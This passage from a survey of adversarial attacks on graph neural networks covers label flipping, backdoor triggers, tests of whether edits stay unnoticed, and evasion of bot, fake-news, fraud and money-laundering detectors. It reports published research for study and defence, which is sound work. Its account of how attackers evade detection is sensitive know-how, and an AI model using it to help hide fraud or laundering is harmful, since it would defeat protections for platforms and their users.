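Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, measured the effect of false labels on an undefended GCN. One of the attacks they used replaces the GCN with a neural tangent kernel, a formula that approximates what a trained network would predict. This lets the attacker estimate the effect of a set of false labels without training a network on them. The table shows the GCN's test accuracy in percent.

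| Known labels flipped | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 74.1 | 79.4 |
| 5% | 76.8 | 74.0 | 73.5 |
| 10% | 64.7 | 67.2 | 69.4 |
| 20% | 53.8 | 36.8 | 48.2 |
| 30% | 46.3 | 33.2 | 35.2 |

Flipping 10% of the known labels on Cora-ML, only 28 nodes, lowered the GCN's accuracy by 18 points, while Metattack's 399 edge changes in 2019 lowered it by about 8. These are separate experiments, but their clean accuracies are within a point of each other. Flipping labels probably did more damage because labels are scarce. The training loss on Cora-ML has fewer than 300 terms, so 28 false labels corrupt about a tenth of them.

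Which attack is easier depends on the system. Fooling a moderator 28 times may be harder than sending 399 friend requests, but if the labels come from user reports, corrupting 28 labels may be much easier.

As with edges, deliberately chosen label errors differ from random ones. Bissessur and colleagues tested three methods designed for random labelling mistakes. With 10% of the labels flipped on Cora-ML, those methods reached between 58.9% and 67.3% accuracy. Two did worse than the undefended GCN, and the third did only slightly better. Their new method, which looks for labels that disagree with their neighbourhood and trains the model on deliberately flipped labels, reached 77.7%.

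The damage was smaller on OGB-arXiv, which has about 169,000 nodes. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 68.4%. Bissessur and colleagues had to run the attack separately on smaller pieces of the graph because it couldn't handle the whole graph at once, so a better attack might do more damage. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* give proofs that no small set of false labels can change a prediction.

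### Backdoors

Metattack and label flipping lower accuracy, which the company might notice, but a backdoor leaves accuracy almost unchanged until the attacker uses it. Before training, the attacker attaches a pattern called a trigger, such as a small group of linked fake accounts, to some nodes and gives those nodes the label he wants, for example "genuine". The model learns to associate the trigger with that label. Later the attacker attaches a trigger to any account he wants the model to label genuine.

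The model trains on the poisoned data by minimising

$$\sum_{v \in V_L} \ell\big(f_\theta(G, v),\, c_v\big) + \sum_{v \in V_P} \ell\big(f_\theta(G + g_v,\, v),\, c^*\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss for one node, $V_P$ is the set of poisoned nodes, $G + g_v$ is the graph with a trigger $g_v$ attached to $v$, and $c^*$ is the label the attacker wants. The first sum teaches the model to label ordinary nodes correctly, and the second teaches it to obey the trigger. Since the two rarely conflict, a test on ordinary nodes doesn't reveal the backdoor.

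Early versions, such as the one in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2020), attached the same random pattern everywhere and targeted the classification of whole graphs. Dai and colleagues found that such patterns work poorly for node classification on a large graph. They are also easy to remove because the fake nodes look unlike the nodes they link to. Deleting the 10% of edges that connect nodes with the least similar features stopped most of these attacks.

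The UGBA attack groups the nodes into clusters and poisons representative ones, which avoids wasting triggers on near-duplicates. It also trains a small neural network to generate a separate trigger for each node, with a penalty for trigger edges that join dissimilar nodes.

Dai and colleagues tested UGBA on OGB-arXiv in the inductive setting, so the attacker couldn't see the test nodes in advance. They poisoned 160 nodes with triggers of at most three nodes each, adding no more than 480 fake nodes. On average across three kinds of GNN, the backdoored models assigned the attacker's label to 96.6% of the nodes with triggers. Accuracy on ordinary nodes was 64.1%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on clean data. After edges between dissimilar nodes were deleted, UGBA still succeeded on 93.1% of its targets, while the best earlier attack's success rate fell from 75.0% to 0.01%.

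Backdoors are a threat in a setting that Metattack's experiments don't cover. The attacker poisons the graph once and can then control the labels the model gives to accounts that don't exist yet, without computing a new attack for each one. But he needs access twice, before training and when he uses the trigger.

Later tests on other data gave similar success rates. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) tested five backdoor attacks on graphs with several types of node. With a budget of 1%, UGBA succeeded 85.0% of the time and a newer attack, DPGBA, 95.6%. With 5%, the rates were 96.2% and 97.5%.

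The attacker doesn't always have to falsify labels. *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (2024) defines a clean-label backdoor as one in which the attacker attaches triggers only to nodes that already have the label he wants. A moderator who rechecked the labels would find nothing wrong. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tested one such attack on training data with missing or wrong labels, and the wrong labels weakened it more.

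The success of these attacks depends on how freely the attacker can design the trigger. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025) tested three known backdoors, including UGBA, on a model that combines graphs with text. The backdoors worked well when the attacker could choose the trigger nodes' attributes, but when the attacker could choose only the nodes' links, they could not achieve both a high success rate and normal accuracy on clean nodes. Making the trigger larger strengthens the attack, but *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) found that larger triggers were easier to detect because their nodes are more strongly correlated with one another.

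## When an edit leaves the true label unchanged

The experiments so far count a changed prediction as the model's mistake, which is fair only if the target's true label stays the same. Günnemann warns that people can check this by eye for an altered picture but not for a large graph. Zügner and colleagues point out that an edge is either present or absent, so an edit can't be arbitrarily small.

### Unnoticeable and label-preserving edits

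An edit is unnoticeable if someone who checks the altered graph would not suspect tampering. It is label-preserving if it doesn't change the target's true label. Neither property implies the other in graphs, whereas in images they usually occur together, because two pictures that nobody can tell apart show the same thing.

A fake account that befriends 5,000 strangers overnight is easy to notice, but it is still fake, so its true label is unchanged. Now suppose the task is to predict which of two clubs a person belongs to, and friendships largely define the clubs. If someone swaps four friends in one club for four in the other, they have as many friends as before, so nothing looks odd, but their true label may have changed.

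Worst-case correctness depends on the true label, so the edits used to test it must preserve that label, whether or not anyone notices them. Whether an edit is noticeable matters separately, because a company can undo an attack it has spotted.

### Nettack's two tests

Nettack makes only edits that pass two tests of unnoticeability. The first compares how many links nodes have before and after the attack. In many real networks the share of nodes with $d$ links is roughly proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$, a pattern known as a power law. The test estimates $\alpha$ for the original graph $G$, for the altered graph $\tilde{G}$, and for the two sets of degrees pooled together, leaving out nodes below a minimum degree. It then computes the likelihood ratio

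$$\Lambda = 2\,\big(\ell_{G} + \ell_{\tilde{G}} - \ell_{\text{pooled}}\big)$$

where each $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the degrees under the fitted power law. If separate power laws fit the two graphs much better than a single one, $\Lambda$ is large and the edit looks suspicious. Nettack accepts an edit only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004.

Zügner and colleagues chose a cutoff of 0.004 instead of the usual 3.84 because an investigator who suspects tampering would rather check many unaltered graphs than miss an altered one. The test statistic for two independent samples from the same power law exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, but exceeds 0.004 about 95% of the time. A few edits can still pass under the lower cutoff because the altered graph is nearly a copy of the original rather than an independent sample.

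The second test covers features. Zügner and colleagues point out that two words that have never appeared together would be conspicuous if they suddenly did. For a node $u$ with the set of features $S_u$, the test gives each new feature $i$ the score

$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|} \sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}$$

where $E_{ij}$ is 1 if some node in the original graph has both features, and $d_j$ is the number of features that occur together with $j$. Nettack may add the feature if its score is more than half of the highest possible score. It may always remove one, since that creates no new combination.

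For example, a paper might contain only two words: "neural", which occurs alongside 10 other words in the dataset, and "method", which occurs alongside 1,000. The highest possible score is $(1/10 + 1/1000)/2 = 0.0505$, and the threshold is half of that, about 0.025. A new word that has occurred with "neural" but not "method" scores 0.05 and passes. One that has occurred with "method" but not "neural" scores 0.0005 and fails, because appearing with such a common word is weak evidence that it fits the paper.

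### What the tests miss

The degree test can't detect edits that leave every node's number of links unchanged. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) describe one such edit in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. An attacker deletes a link between two genuine accounts and a link between two fakes, then connects each genuine account to a different fake. All four accounts have as many links as before, so $\Lambda$ is exactly zero. By repeating this often enough, an attacker can turn a graph in which most links join nodes of the same class into one in which most join different classes. The test also pools degrees across the whole graph, so a large change to one node's neighbourhood may have little effect on the result when there are thousands of other nodes.

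The feature test can accept combinations it was meant to exclude. Suppose an account has three features, one of which is "joined this month", and each occurs alongside 10 others. If "member for ten years" has occurred with the other two, it scores two thirds of the maximum and passes, even though no account has ever had it together with "joined this month". The test also doesn't account for which class a feature indicates, so it can accept a word that fits well with the rest of an abstract but is strong evidence for a different research area.

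Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, measured how easily an attacker can get past such tests. They examined four, including Nettack's degree test. Their attacker computed four times as many harmful edges for Cora as he needed, then kept those that raised the test's score the least. This lowered the scores by 64% to 100%, while the attack became weaker by at most two percentage points of accuracy. For two of the tests, including Nettack's, it became slightly stronger. None of the four found a statistically significant change until the attacker had added more than 10% of the number of original edges. (That is at the usual 5% level, so it doesn't mean that these attacks would pass Nettack's much lower cutoff.)

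Another of the four tests measures homophily by checking whether nodes still have features similar to their neighbours'. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) proposed it for attackers who add new nodes. Gosch and colleagues note that adding or deleting edges barely affects this measure. An attacker can also link the target to nodes of another class that have similar features, which changes the evidence about the target's class but not the score. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) used the same test on attacked graphs from two fake-news datasets and found no significant drop in homophily, even with a budget of 25%. It concludes that the attacks are unnoticeable by this measure, but the result may also mean that the measure isn't very sensitive.

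Jo and colleagues propose replacing fixed rules with a GNN that learns to score how likely each edge is to be an attack edge. The GNN identified attack edges better than eleven other methods in 23 of 28 comparisons. It is a better test of unnoticeability, but it doesn't show whether an edge changes the target's true label.

### How many links reverse the best label

Testing directly whether an edit preserves a node's true label requires knowing the correct label after every possible edit. This is possible if the graph comes from a known random process.

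Suppose there are two equally common classes, A and B, and that links within a class are four times as likely as links between classes. The target's features favour A with log-odds of 1, which means that A is $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as likely as B on the features alone. The target has three neighbours, all in class A. Each of them multiplies the odds by four, which adds $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ to the log-odds. Ignoring the small amount of evidence from absent links, the total is

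$$1 + 3 \ln 4 \approx 5.16$$

so the probability of A is over 99%. Each link to a node in class B subtracts 1.39, and so does deleting a link to a node in class A. After $k$ new links to class B the result is:

| New links to class B | Log-odds for A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.16 | 99% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 4 | −0.39 | 40% |
| 5 | −1.77 | 15% |

The best label, meaning the most likely class given all the evidence, stays the same after three links but reverses after four. Nettack's original experiment used a budget of the target's degree plus 2, which allows five links here. A model that still predicts "A" after five links counts as robust by the usual definition, although its prediction is probably wrong for a node with this neighbourhood.

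The safe number of links depends on the node. If the features favoured A with log-odds of 3, reversing the label would take six links, and the budget of five would be safe. If instead one of the three original neighbours belonged to class B, two new links would be enough to reverse the label.

### Over-robustness

Gosch and colleagues formalized this idea by comparing the model $f$ with a reference classifier $g$ that always gives the best label. Suppose $f$ and $g$ give a node the same label on the original graph. An altered graph is an adversarial example if $f$'s label for the node changes but $g$'s doesn't, and an over-robust example if $g$'s label changes but $f$'s doesn't. A model that labels every account "genuine" has no adversarial examples, but it is over-robust wherever an edit changes the best label.

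The experiments use synthetic graphs from a contextual stochastic block model. For each node, the model picks one of two classes by a coin toss and draws 21 features from a bell curve around that class's average. It links the node to each earlier node with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't. These values match Cora, where a paper averages about 3.2 links within its class and 0.7 outside it. The ratio of the two link probabilities, 4.2, is close to the ratio in the example above.

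Each graph had 1,000 nodes. Gosch and colleagues added a new node 1,000 times, connected it to nodes of the other class, and calculated whether the best label had changed. They repeated this on ten graphs for each value of $K$, the distance between the two classes' average features in standard deviations. When $K$ is small, the features do little to distinguish the classes, so the edges matter a lot. All figures in the table are percentages.

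| | $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy, features only | 59.0 | 68.4 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| Best possible accuracy, features and edges | 90.3 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 97.4 | 99.8 |
| **Nodes whose best label changes after:** | | | | | |
| 1 new link | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 new links | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| As many new links as the node's degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
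| Degree plus 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

With $K=1$ and a budget of the degree plus 2, the perturbation set of almost every node contains a graph on which the best label is different. Such graphs may not make up most of the set, since the edits were chosen to change the label. But worst-case robustness covers every graph in the set, so one such graph makes the requirement conflict with the best label. The conflict nearly disappears at $K=5$, where the features determine the label and a GNN is hardly needed.

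The next experiment measured how much of a GNN's robustness lies beyond the point where the best label changes. If a model withstands five edits and the best label changes at the fourth, only three of the five count as legitimate, so 40% of its robustness is over-robustness. With $K=0.5$ and a budget equal to the node's degree, a GCN's over-robustness was 30.3% under a deliberately weak attack, which links the target to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. Under Nettack, it was 11.4%. With $K=2$, the two figures were 14.1% and 0.8%. Over-robustness depends heavily on the attack because a strong one usually changes the GCN's prediction before the best label changes.

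Gosch and colleagues found almost the same over-robustness with and without Nettack's degree test on synthetic graphs whose degrees do follow a power law.

Part of the gap arises because the reference classifier uses the labels of all the other nodes, while a GCN takes only their features as input. If a neighbour from class B has features typical of class A, nothing in the GCN's input identifies the link as evidence for B. Label propagation provides this information by spreading the known labels along the edges. Adding it to the GCN at $K=0.5$ lowered over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9% and raised accuracy from 71.5% to 86.1%.

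Gosch and colleagues also found many true adversarial examples in the same perturbation sets, so their results don't invalidate the earlier attacks. One GNN can be both over-robust and vulnerable to adversarial edits. When new links on Cora-ML went to similar-looking nodes of another class, for most test nodes a GCN's prediction survived more edits than the node had links. For nodes with a single link, the median was over ten edits. Yet Zhang and colleagues needed only about 1.3 well-chosen edits per target to change predictions on Cora. Gosch and colleagues only conjecture that the predictions surviving the most edits on Cora-ML are over-robust, because nobody can calculate the best label there.

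Excluding label-changing edits from a robustness score can also change how models rank. On the synthetic graphs, the ranking stayed the same under strong attacks but could change considerably under weak ones, because some models scored well only by keeping the same prediction after edits that should have changed it.

Gosch and colleagues also prove that, when robustness means following the reference classifier, it doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The classifier that always gives the best label is as accurate as possible and, by definition, has neither adversarial nor over-robust examples. The proof covers classifying one newly added node. It doesn't show that a GNN can represent this classifier or that training would find it.

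### Budgets for each node

The most direct remedy is a local budget, which limits the edits to each node according to its degree. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, a global budget of 5% on Cora-ML allows 399 edits, about 70 times the average node's number of links. (The paper gives 798, apparently because it counts each edge in both directions.) In the paper's experiments, a notable number of the nodes whose predictions flipped had received more edits than they had links.

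The paper therefore limits the edge changes at each node to half its degree, rounded down, in addition to the global budget. With 25% of the edges changed, a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell from 82.5% to 38.0% without the per-node limit and to 48.5% with it. The limit also affects training on attacked graphs. On a small social network, a model trained without the limit learned to ignore the edges almost completely, while one trained with it still used them.

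In the log-odds example, the target has three links, so this rule allows one edit, which is well within the safe range. But the rule gives a node with only one link a budget of zero, although a real attacker could easily add a link to it. A budget based on degree alone also can't guarantee that the true label stays the same. In the synthetic graphs with $K=1$, a single new link changed the best label of 9.1% of nodes.

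Later work still uses budgets but has not settled what they should be. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) says that the altered graph should be semantically close to the original, but it measures closeness by the number of edits. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* tests local budgets of 1, 2 and 5. For the target with three links, a budget of 5 would again include edits that reverse the best label. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* still defines its perturbation set as all graphs within a set distance of the clean one.

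A more precise option is to use a list of fragile edges, as Liu and colleagues do. An analyst who knows that certain links define a node's class, such as membership of a club's official group, can leave them off the list and allow edits only to the others. This requires knowledge of the application, which a general benchmark can't include.

### Labels that edges can't change

A company looking for fake accounts can object that none of this applies to it, because adding friendships doesn't make a fake account genuine. The same is arguably true of the citation networks, since adding four false citations to a paper on neural networks doesn't turn it into a paper on learning theory.

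The objection applies even to the synthetic graphs, where a coin toss fixes each node's class before the node has any edges, so no later edit can change it. When Gosch and colleagues say that an edit changes the ground-truth label, they mean that a different class has become the most likely one. That calculation assumes that the edges arose in the ordinary way. Edges added by an attacker are not real evidence about the target, and someone who knew about the attack would disregard them.

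When the label is a fact such as whether an account is fake, it makes sense to require the right answer after any number of edits to the account's edges. But a model may not be able to do this without making mistakes on other accounts, because it has to give the same label to two accounts with identical data, even if one is a disguised fake and the other an ordinary user.

In the log-odds example, let A stand for "fake" and B for "genuine". After five new links, the fake account looks like an ordinary account with three fake friends and five genuine ones. Out of 100 ordinary accounts with this neighbourhood and these features, about 85 are genuine. A model that labels every account that looks like this "fake" catches the attacker but wrongly accuses those 85 users. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, "fake" is the better label only when there are more than about 70 disguised accounts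 for every 100 of these ordinary ones. The threshold is lower if missing a fake does more harm than accusing a genuine user.

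## Social networks and fraud detection

Most of the experiments so far used citation networks, where few people gain from a wrong label. Bot operators, publishers of false news and money launderers benefit from being misclassified, so systems meant to detect them are a better test of the security argument.

### What the graphs contain and who can change them

Detectors of fake accounts usually treat accounts as nodes and follows or friendships as edges. *My Brother Helps Me* (Wang, Nie et al., 2023) studies Twitter bots and gives each account features such as its description, posts and follower count. *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (Wang, Dou et al., 2023) uses a graph whose nodes are users and posts, with an edge between a user and each post they shared. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024) studies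 graphs of news articles, Yelp reviews and insurance claims. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi et al., 2026) treats every payment as a separate edge, so two bank accounts can have many edges between them.

| Task | Nodes | Edges | Labels | What an outsider can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | Accounts | Follows, friendships | Human or bot | His accounts' profiles and whom they follow |
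| False news | Users and posts | Shares | Real or fake (posts only) | What his accounts share |
| Review and insurance fraud | Reviews or claims | Relations between them | Honest or fraudulent | Which reviews or claims he submits |
| Money laundering | Bank accounts | Payments | Legitimate or illicit | Where his own payments go |

Some of these changes are harder to make than others. Anyone can open an account and follow strangers, but a fake account gains a real follower only if a genuine user chooses to follow it. Wang, Nie and colleagues therefore give the attacker's new account no followers, so that he doesn't have to buy any. They also allow it at most 100 active days, while the average account in one of their datasets has 2,128. The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) describes an attack that changes only numbers of this kind, such as followers, posts and active days,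 but a real attacker can add posts immediately, while he has to wait for active days to accumulate.

Wang, Dou and colleagues let the attacker add shares but not delete them, because the platform may keep a record of a deleted share. They divide the attacker's accounts into three groups and rank them by cost and influence, without giving prices. Bots are cheap but have little influence because they have almost no history. Paid crowd workers with a credible history are expensive and have the most influence. "Cyborg" accounts, which a person registers and a program partly runs, fall in between.

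A budget that counts edges ignores these differences. A more realistic one would be

$$c_{\text{acc}}\, n + c_{\text{own}}\, m_{\text{own}} + c_{\text{gen}}\, m_{\text{gen}} \le C$$

where $n$ is the number of new accounts, $m_{\text{own}}$ the number of links that the attacker can make alone, $m_{\text{gen}}$ the number that need a genuine user's agreement, and $C$ the money he can spend. Take the one-layer averaging example, in which the fake target and its two friends have scores that add up to 2.5. Two links to established users who score −2 flip the label. New accounts with no history might score only −0.5, so the attacker would need six of them. If a genuine user's agreement costs \$5, a new account costs \$1 and links between his own accounts are free, the six new accounts cost \$6 and the two genuine links \$10. The attack with three times as many edges is the cheaper one.

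### Node injection

In a node injection attack, the attacker adds new nodes and leaves all existing nodes and links alone. The adjacency matrix grows to

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & P^{\top} \\ P & Q \end{bmatrix}$$

where $A$ is the original matrix, $P$ records the links between new and old nodes, and $Q$ records the links among the new nodes. Fang and colleagues set $Q$ to zero, while Choi and colleagues let the new nodes link to each other. The feature matrix gains one row for each new node, which the attacker fills in.

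Injection fits social networks better than free rewiring, because attackers can't easily tamper with other users' relationships or profiles. It is also easy to combine with a direct attack, because the owner of a fake account can open a second account and link the two without anyone else's approval.

A standard GCN makes this more effective because it gives more weight to neighbours with few links. If we count each node's link to itself, a new account linked only to the target has $d=2$, and a friend with 26 friends has $d=27$. In one layer, the new account therefore gets $\sqrt{27/2} \approx 3.7$ times the friend's weight, even though it has no history.

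### Hiding a bot behind one new account

*Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2021) studies how much damage one new node can do. Wang, Nie and colleagues adapted the paper's method, G-NIA, to bot detection. The attacker adds one account and one "follow" link, and wants the detector to label both the target bot and the new account as human. The attacker can see the social network but knows nothing about the detector, so he uses a surrogate detector to design the new account.

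Four GNN detectors were tested on the Twitter datasets Cresci-2015 and TwiBot-22, using five pieces of about 50,000 accounts each for TwiBot-22. After the attack, the detectors labelled about 95% of the target bots as human on Cresci-2015, and between 74% and 94% on TwiBot-22. On average, the detectors caught at most 13% of the new accounts.

These figures may overstate the attack's effect, because the result tables don't include the share of bots that each detector missed before the attack. On TwiBot-22 that share may have been large, since only about 9% of the accounts are bots and a detector can score well by labelling nearly every account human. Weaker versions of the attack also worked about as well as the full attack against the detector based on R-GCN, a GCN with separate weights for each type of link. The full attack succeeded 73.7% of the time, compared with 74.4% when the link was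 chosen at random and 74.9% when the new account was a copy of the target bot, which should hardly make the target look more human. The most likely explanation is that this detector already missed most of the targets.

The design of the new account mattered more for keeping that account hidden. The detectors caught 27% to 39% of the copies but 3% to 13% of the designed accounts.

### Two hundred controlled accounts

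*RoBCtrl* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy before the attack. The attacker controls 100 bots, 50 cyborg accounts and 50 new accounts, whose features come from a generative model that imitates existing accounts with small changes. The attacker can see the graph and the accounts' features but not the detector. A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error on a surrogate GCN, then chooses which links the accounts should add.

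The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the attack for three of the six detectors. The graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The last row shows the accuracy, calculated from the class sizes, of a detector that gives every labelled account the more common label.

| | TwiBot-20 | MGTAB-Large | Cresci-15 | MGTAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original edges per account | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 167 |
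| Added edges, as % of the original | 4 | 4 | 15 | 0.35 |
| GCN | 79.1 → 71.9 | 83.3 → 70.8 | 91.8 → 63.2 | 78.5 → 76.1 |
| GAT | 85.5 → 54.1 | 83.4 → 72.2 | 92.0 → 48.2 | 73.0 → 72.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 85.4 → 84.0 | 86.5 → 84.6 | 95.1 → 56.6 | 85.7 → 83.4 |
| Same label for everyone | 55.7 | 73.1 | 63.2 | 73.1 |

On Cresci-15, the attack left the GCN no more accurate than a detector that labels every account a bot, and the other two did worse. Adding edges at random lowered the GCN's accuracy only to 89.2%. However, the main results come from a single random seed. Over five runs on Cresci-15, accuracy after the attack averaged 65.4%, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points.

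Yang and colleagues attribute the small effect on MGTAB to its density, since a few thousand new links hardly matter among 1.7 million. This is plausible for the GCN and GraphSAGE. But the GAT had almost no useful accuracy to lose, because even before the attack it did no better than labelling every account human. The GCN's 12.5-point fall on MGTAB-Large is more serious than its size suggests, because it took the model below that baseline.

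GraphSAGE held up well on the two largest graphs. Yang and colleagues suggest that it often skips the few false links because it uses only a sample of each node's neighbours. Sampling didn't help on Cresci-15, where false links made up a much larger share of all links.

### Sharing real news to protect false news

A publisher of false news controls what his own accounts share, though he can't stop strangers from sharing his story. Wang, Dou and colleagues mainly study an indirect attack, in which accounts that have already shared the false story then share other posts. In a two-layer GNN, the features of a real post reach the false story through an account that shared both.

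The data come from Twitter posts about stories checked by the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and GossipCop. In the PolitiFact experiment, the attacker controls 170 accounts, each of which may add one to five shares to a graph with over a million shares. The attacker knows which type of GNN the detector uses but not its weights. After the attack, a GCN misclassified 92% of the targeted false stories, compared with 45% when the same kinds of account shared posts at random. The figures were 33% and 14% for a GAT, and 28% and 13% for GraphSAGE. Random sharing is a better baseline than zero because the success rate includes any targets the detector would have misclassified without the attack.

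Popular stories were much harder to attack. In a test that used only crowd workers, the GCN misclassified 30% of the PolitiFact stories with fewer than ten shares and 6% of those with more than 100. Attacks on single nodes showed the same effect of degree. This is only partly reassuring, because every popular story starts with a few shares, and a correct label would prevent the most harm at that stage.

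With the same budget, crowd workers did more damage than bots or cyborgs. Their accounts had shared more than 20 stories, all of them real. A good history therefore makes an account more useful to an attacker, and Wang, Dou and colleagues advise platforms to watch apparently good users as closely as suspected bots.

### Fraud gangs

Choi and colleagues consider attackers who work together to protect a group of fraudulent nodes. The gang adds new nodes after the detector has been trained, using a program called MonTi to choose all their features and links at once. The number of new nodes is limited to about 5% of the gang and its direct neighbours combined, or 20% for insurance claims. This limit is capped for large gangs and is at least one node for small ones. As in the bot experiments, the gang sees the graph but computes the attack on a surrogate GCN.

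The detectors in the table were designed to detect fraud even when fraudsters surround themselves with honest nodes. The figures are the percentage of the gangs' fraudulent nodes that each detector labelled honest, before and after the attack.

| | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 48.0 → 88.4 | 55.6 → 89.4 | 21.7 → 41.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 29.8 → 55.6 | 59.1 → 94.2 | 28.0 → 29.6 |
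| Insurance claims | 16.4 → 18.6 | 16.2 → 19.8 | 15.7 → 27.3 |

The damage depends heavily on the detector and the data. On insurance claims, MonTi hardly affected CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, which are built for fraud detection. But when it attacked an ordinary GCN using another GCN as the surrogate, the share of fraud the detector missed rose from 27.7% to 99.5%. Choosing a specialized detector can evidently make a large difference, though specialization did not protect CARE-GNN or PC-GNN on news articles.

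Much of the damage didn't require careful design. On news articles, CARE-GNN still missed 78.2% of the fraud when each new node copied the features of a randomly chosen article, and 79.6% when the links were random. About three quarters of the articles in this graph are genuine, so a random copy usually gives the gang a neighbour that looks honest. GAGA was harder to fool with random features, missing 25.7% of the fraud, compared with 43.7% under the full attack in the same test.

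Large gangs gained the most. CARE-GNN's miss rate rose from 48.0% to 58.7% for gangs with at most ten nodes in their neighbourhood, and from 55.0% to 98.7% for those with more than 1,000. However, the larger gangs could also add more nodes, because the budget grows with the neighbourhood until it reaches the cap.

The effort needed to add an edge is also less clear here than on a social network. In the news graph, an edge joins two articles that several of the same users tweeted. To add one, a gang has to get several accounts to tweet both articles, but the experiment counts this as a single edit.

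### Rerouting payments

Attacks on money laundering detectors have to work differently, because one entry in an adjacency matrix can't distinguish between several payments from one account to another. In the datasets that Heijmans and colleagues use, more than half of the connected pairs have several payments, and these pairs make up over 91% of all payments. They therefore use an incidence matrix, which has a row for each account and a column for each payment. A column contains −1 for the sender, 1 for the recipient and 0 for everyone else. The attacker can then redirect one payment without changing the others between the same two accounts.

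Each edit changes a payment's recipient but not its sender, since a launderer can choose where he sends money but not who sends it to him. The attacker in this study knows the model's weights and all the labels, and he can redirect any payment in the network. Heijmans and colleagues accept that real launderers may not have such control and present the attack as a worst case. Their optimised attacks lowered detection performance substantially more than simple baselines did.

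To keep the edits plausible, the attack penalizes changes to the number of short cycles, in which money returns to its starting point after two or three payments, since a bank could notice a sudden change in these counts. But a launderer also needs his money to arrive at a useful destination, and neither the budget nor the cycle counts guarantee that. The attack therefore probably allows some rerouted graphs that a launderer would not want to use.

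### Whether fake accounts stand out

Injected accounts may be easy to create but hard to make convincing. Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, observe that an attacker controls a new account's features and links but not the features of the genuine accounts around it. Genuine accounts tend to resemble the accounts they interact with. The paper's detector learns this relationship from accounts assumed to be legitimate, without any examples of fraud, and flags accounts that don't fit it.

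The detector was tested on Ethereum wallets, some of them used for phishing, and on banned Reddit users. The simulated attackers included one who surrounds his account with 50 interlinked decoys and one who links it to the ten best-connected legitimate accounts. Against every attack that didn't use the detector's own gradients, the detector rated a randomly chosen fake account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen legitimate one at least 96% of the time.

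This supports the idea that a believable neighbourhood is hard to build. However, two of the four attacks surround the fake account with random noise, which a careful attacker would avoid. The detector also has a target false-positive rate of 5%. On a network of 153,000 accounts, about the size of the Ethereum graph, that would mean more than 7,000 false alarms to check.

Links can also make evasion harder. *Non-Intrusive Graph-Based Bot Detection for E-Commerce Using Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2026) looks for bots among visitors to an online shop, using a graph that links each visit to the pages viewed. When the bots changed one to three of these edges, for example by also opening popular pages, GraphSAGE held up better than a model that classified each visit separately. But the edits followed simple rules, so the result shows robustness to one plausible evasion strategy without establishing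 robustness to the worst edits allowed.

### From datasets to live platforms

These experiments all used stored datasets and detectors that the researchers had trained themselves. Many of the accounts and posts are real, but the attacks are simulated. On a live platform, an attacker would usually see only part of the graph, and the platform could suspend the attacker's accounts during the attack. Yang and colleagues note that repeatedly testing a detector could expose an attacker.

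There is better evidence that criminals change the graph than that they find the edits that do the most damage to a GNN. Heijmans and colleagues list documented tactics of money launderers, who split large transfers, send money through intermediaries and time payments to stay below reporting thresholds. These tactics change the edges that a GNN uses, but launderers can use them to get around fixed reporting rules, so their use doesn't show that anyone has found the most damaging edits.

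*Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) simulates a social network of bots run by language models and tries to give it a realistic structure. GNN detectors reached F1 scores of 60–70% on it, compared with 85–95% on older datasets. (F1 combines the share of bots caught with the share of flagged accounts that are bots.) Because the datasets differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an attack. But it suggests that bots that behave more like people can cause many errors, even if nobody optimises their links against a particular detector.

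### The objection that platforms use many signals

Fooling a GNN may achieve little if the platform also checks the text of posts, looks for suspicious devices and sends doubtful cases to a moderator.

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) adds a fraud pattern involving several accounts to PaySim, a set of simulated payments. A model that classified each transaction without graph features caught 30 of the 39 test payments in the pattern, and a model with graph features caught all 39. A detector might therefore still catch most of an attacker's payments even if he made the graph features useless. However, the paper did not test either model against attempts to evade it, and payments from the same fraud ring could appear in both the training and the test data.

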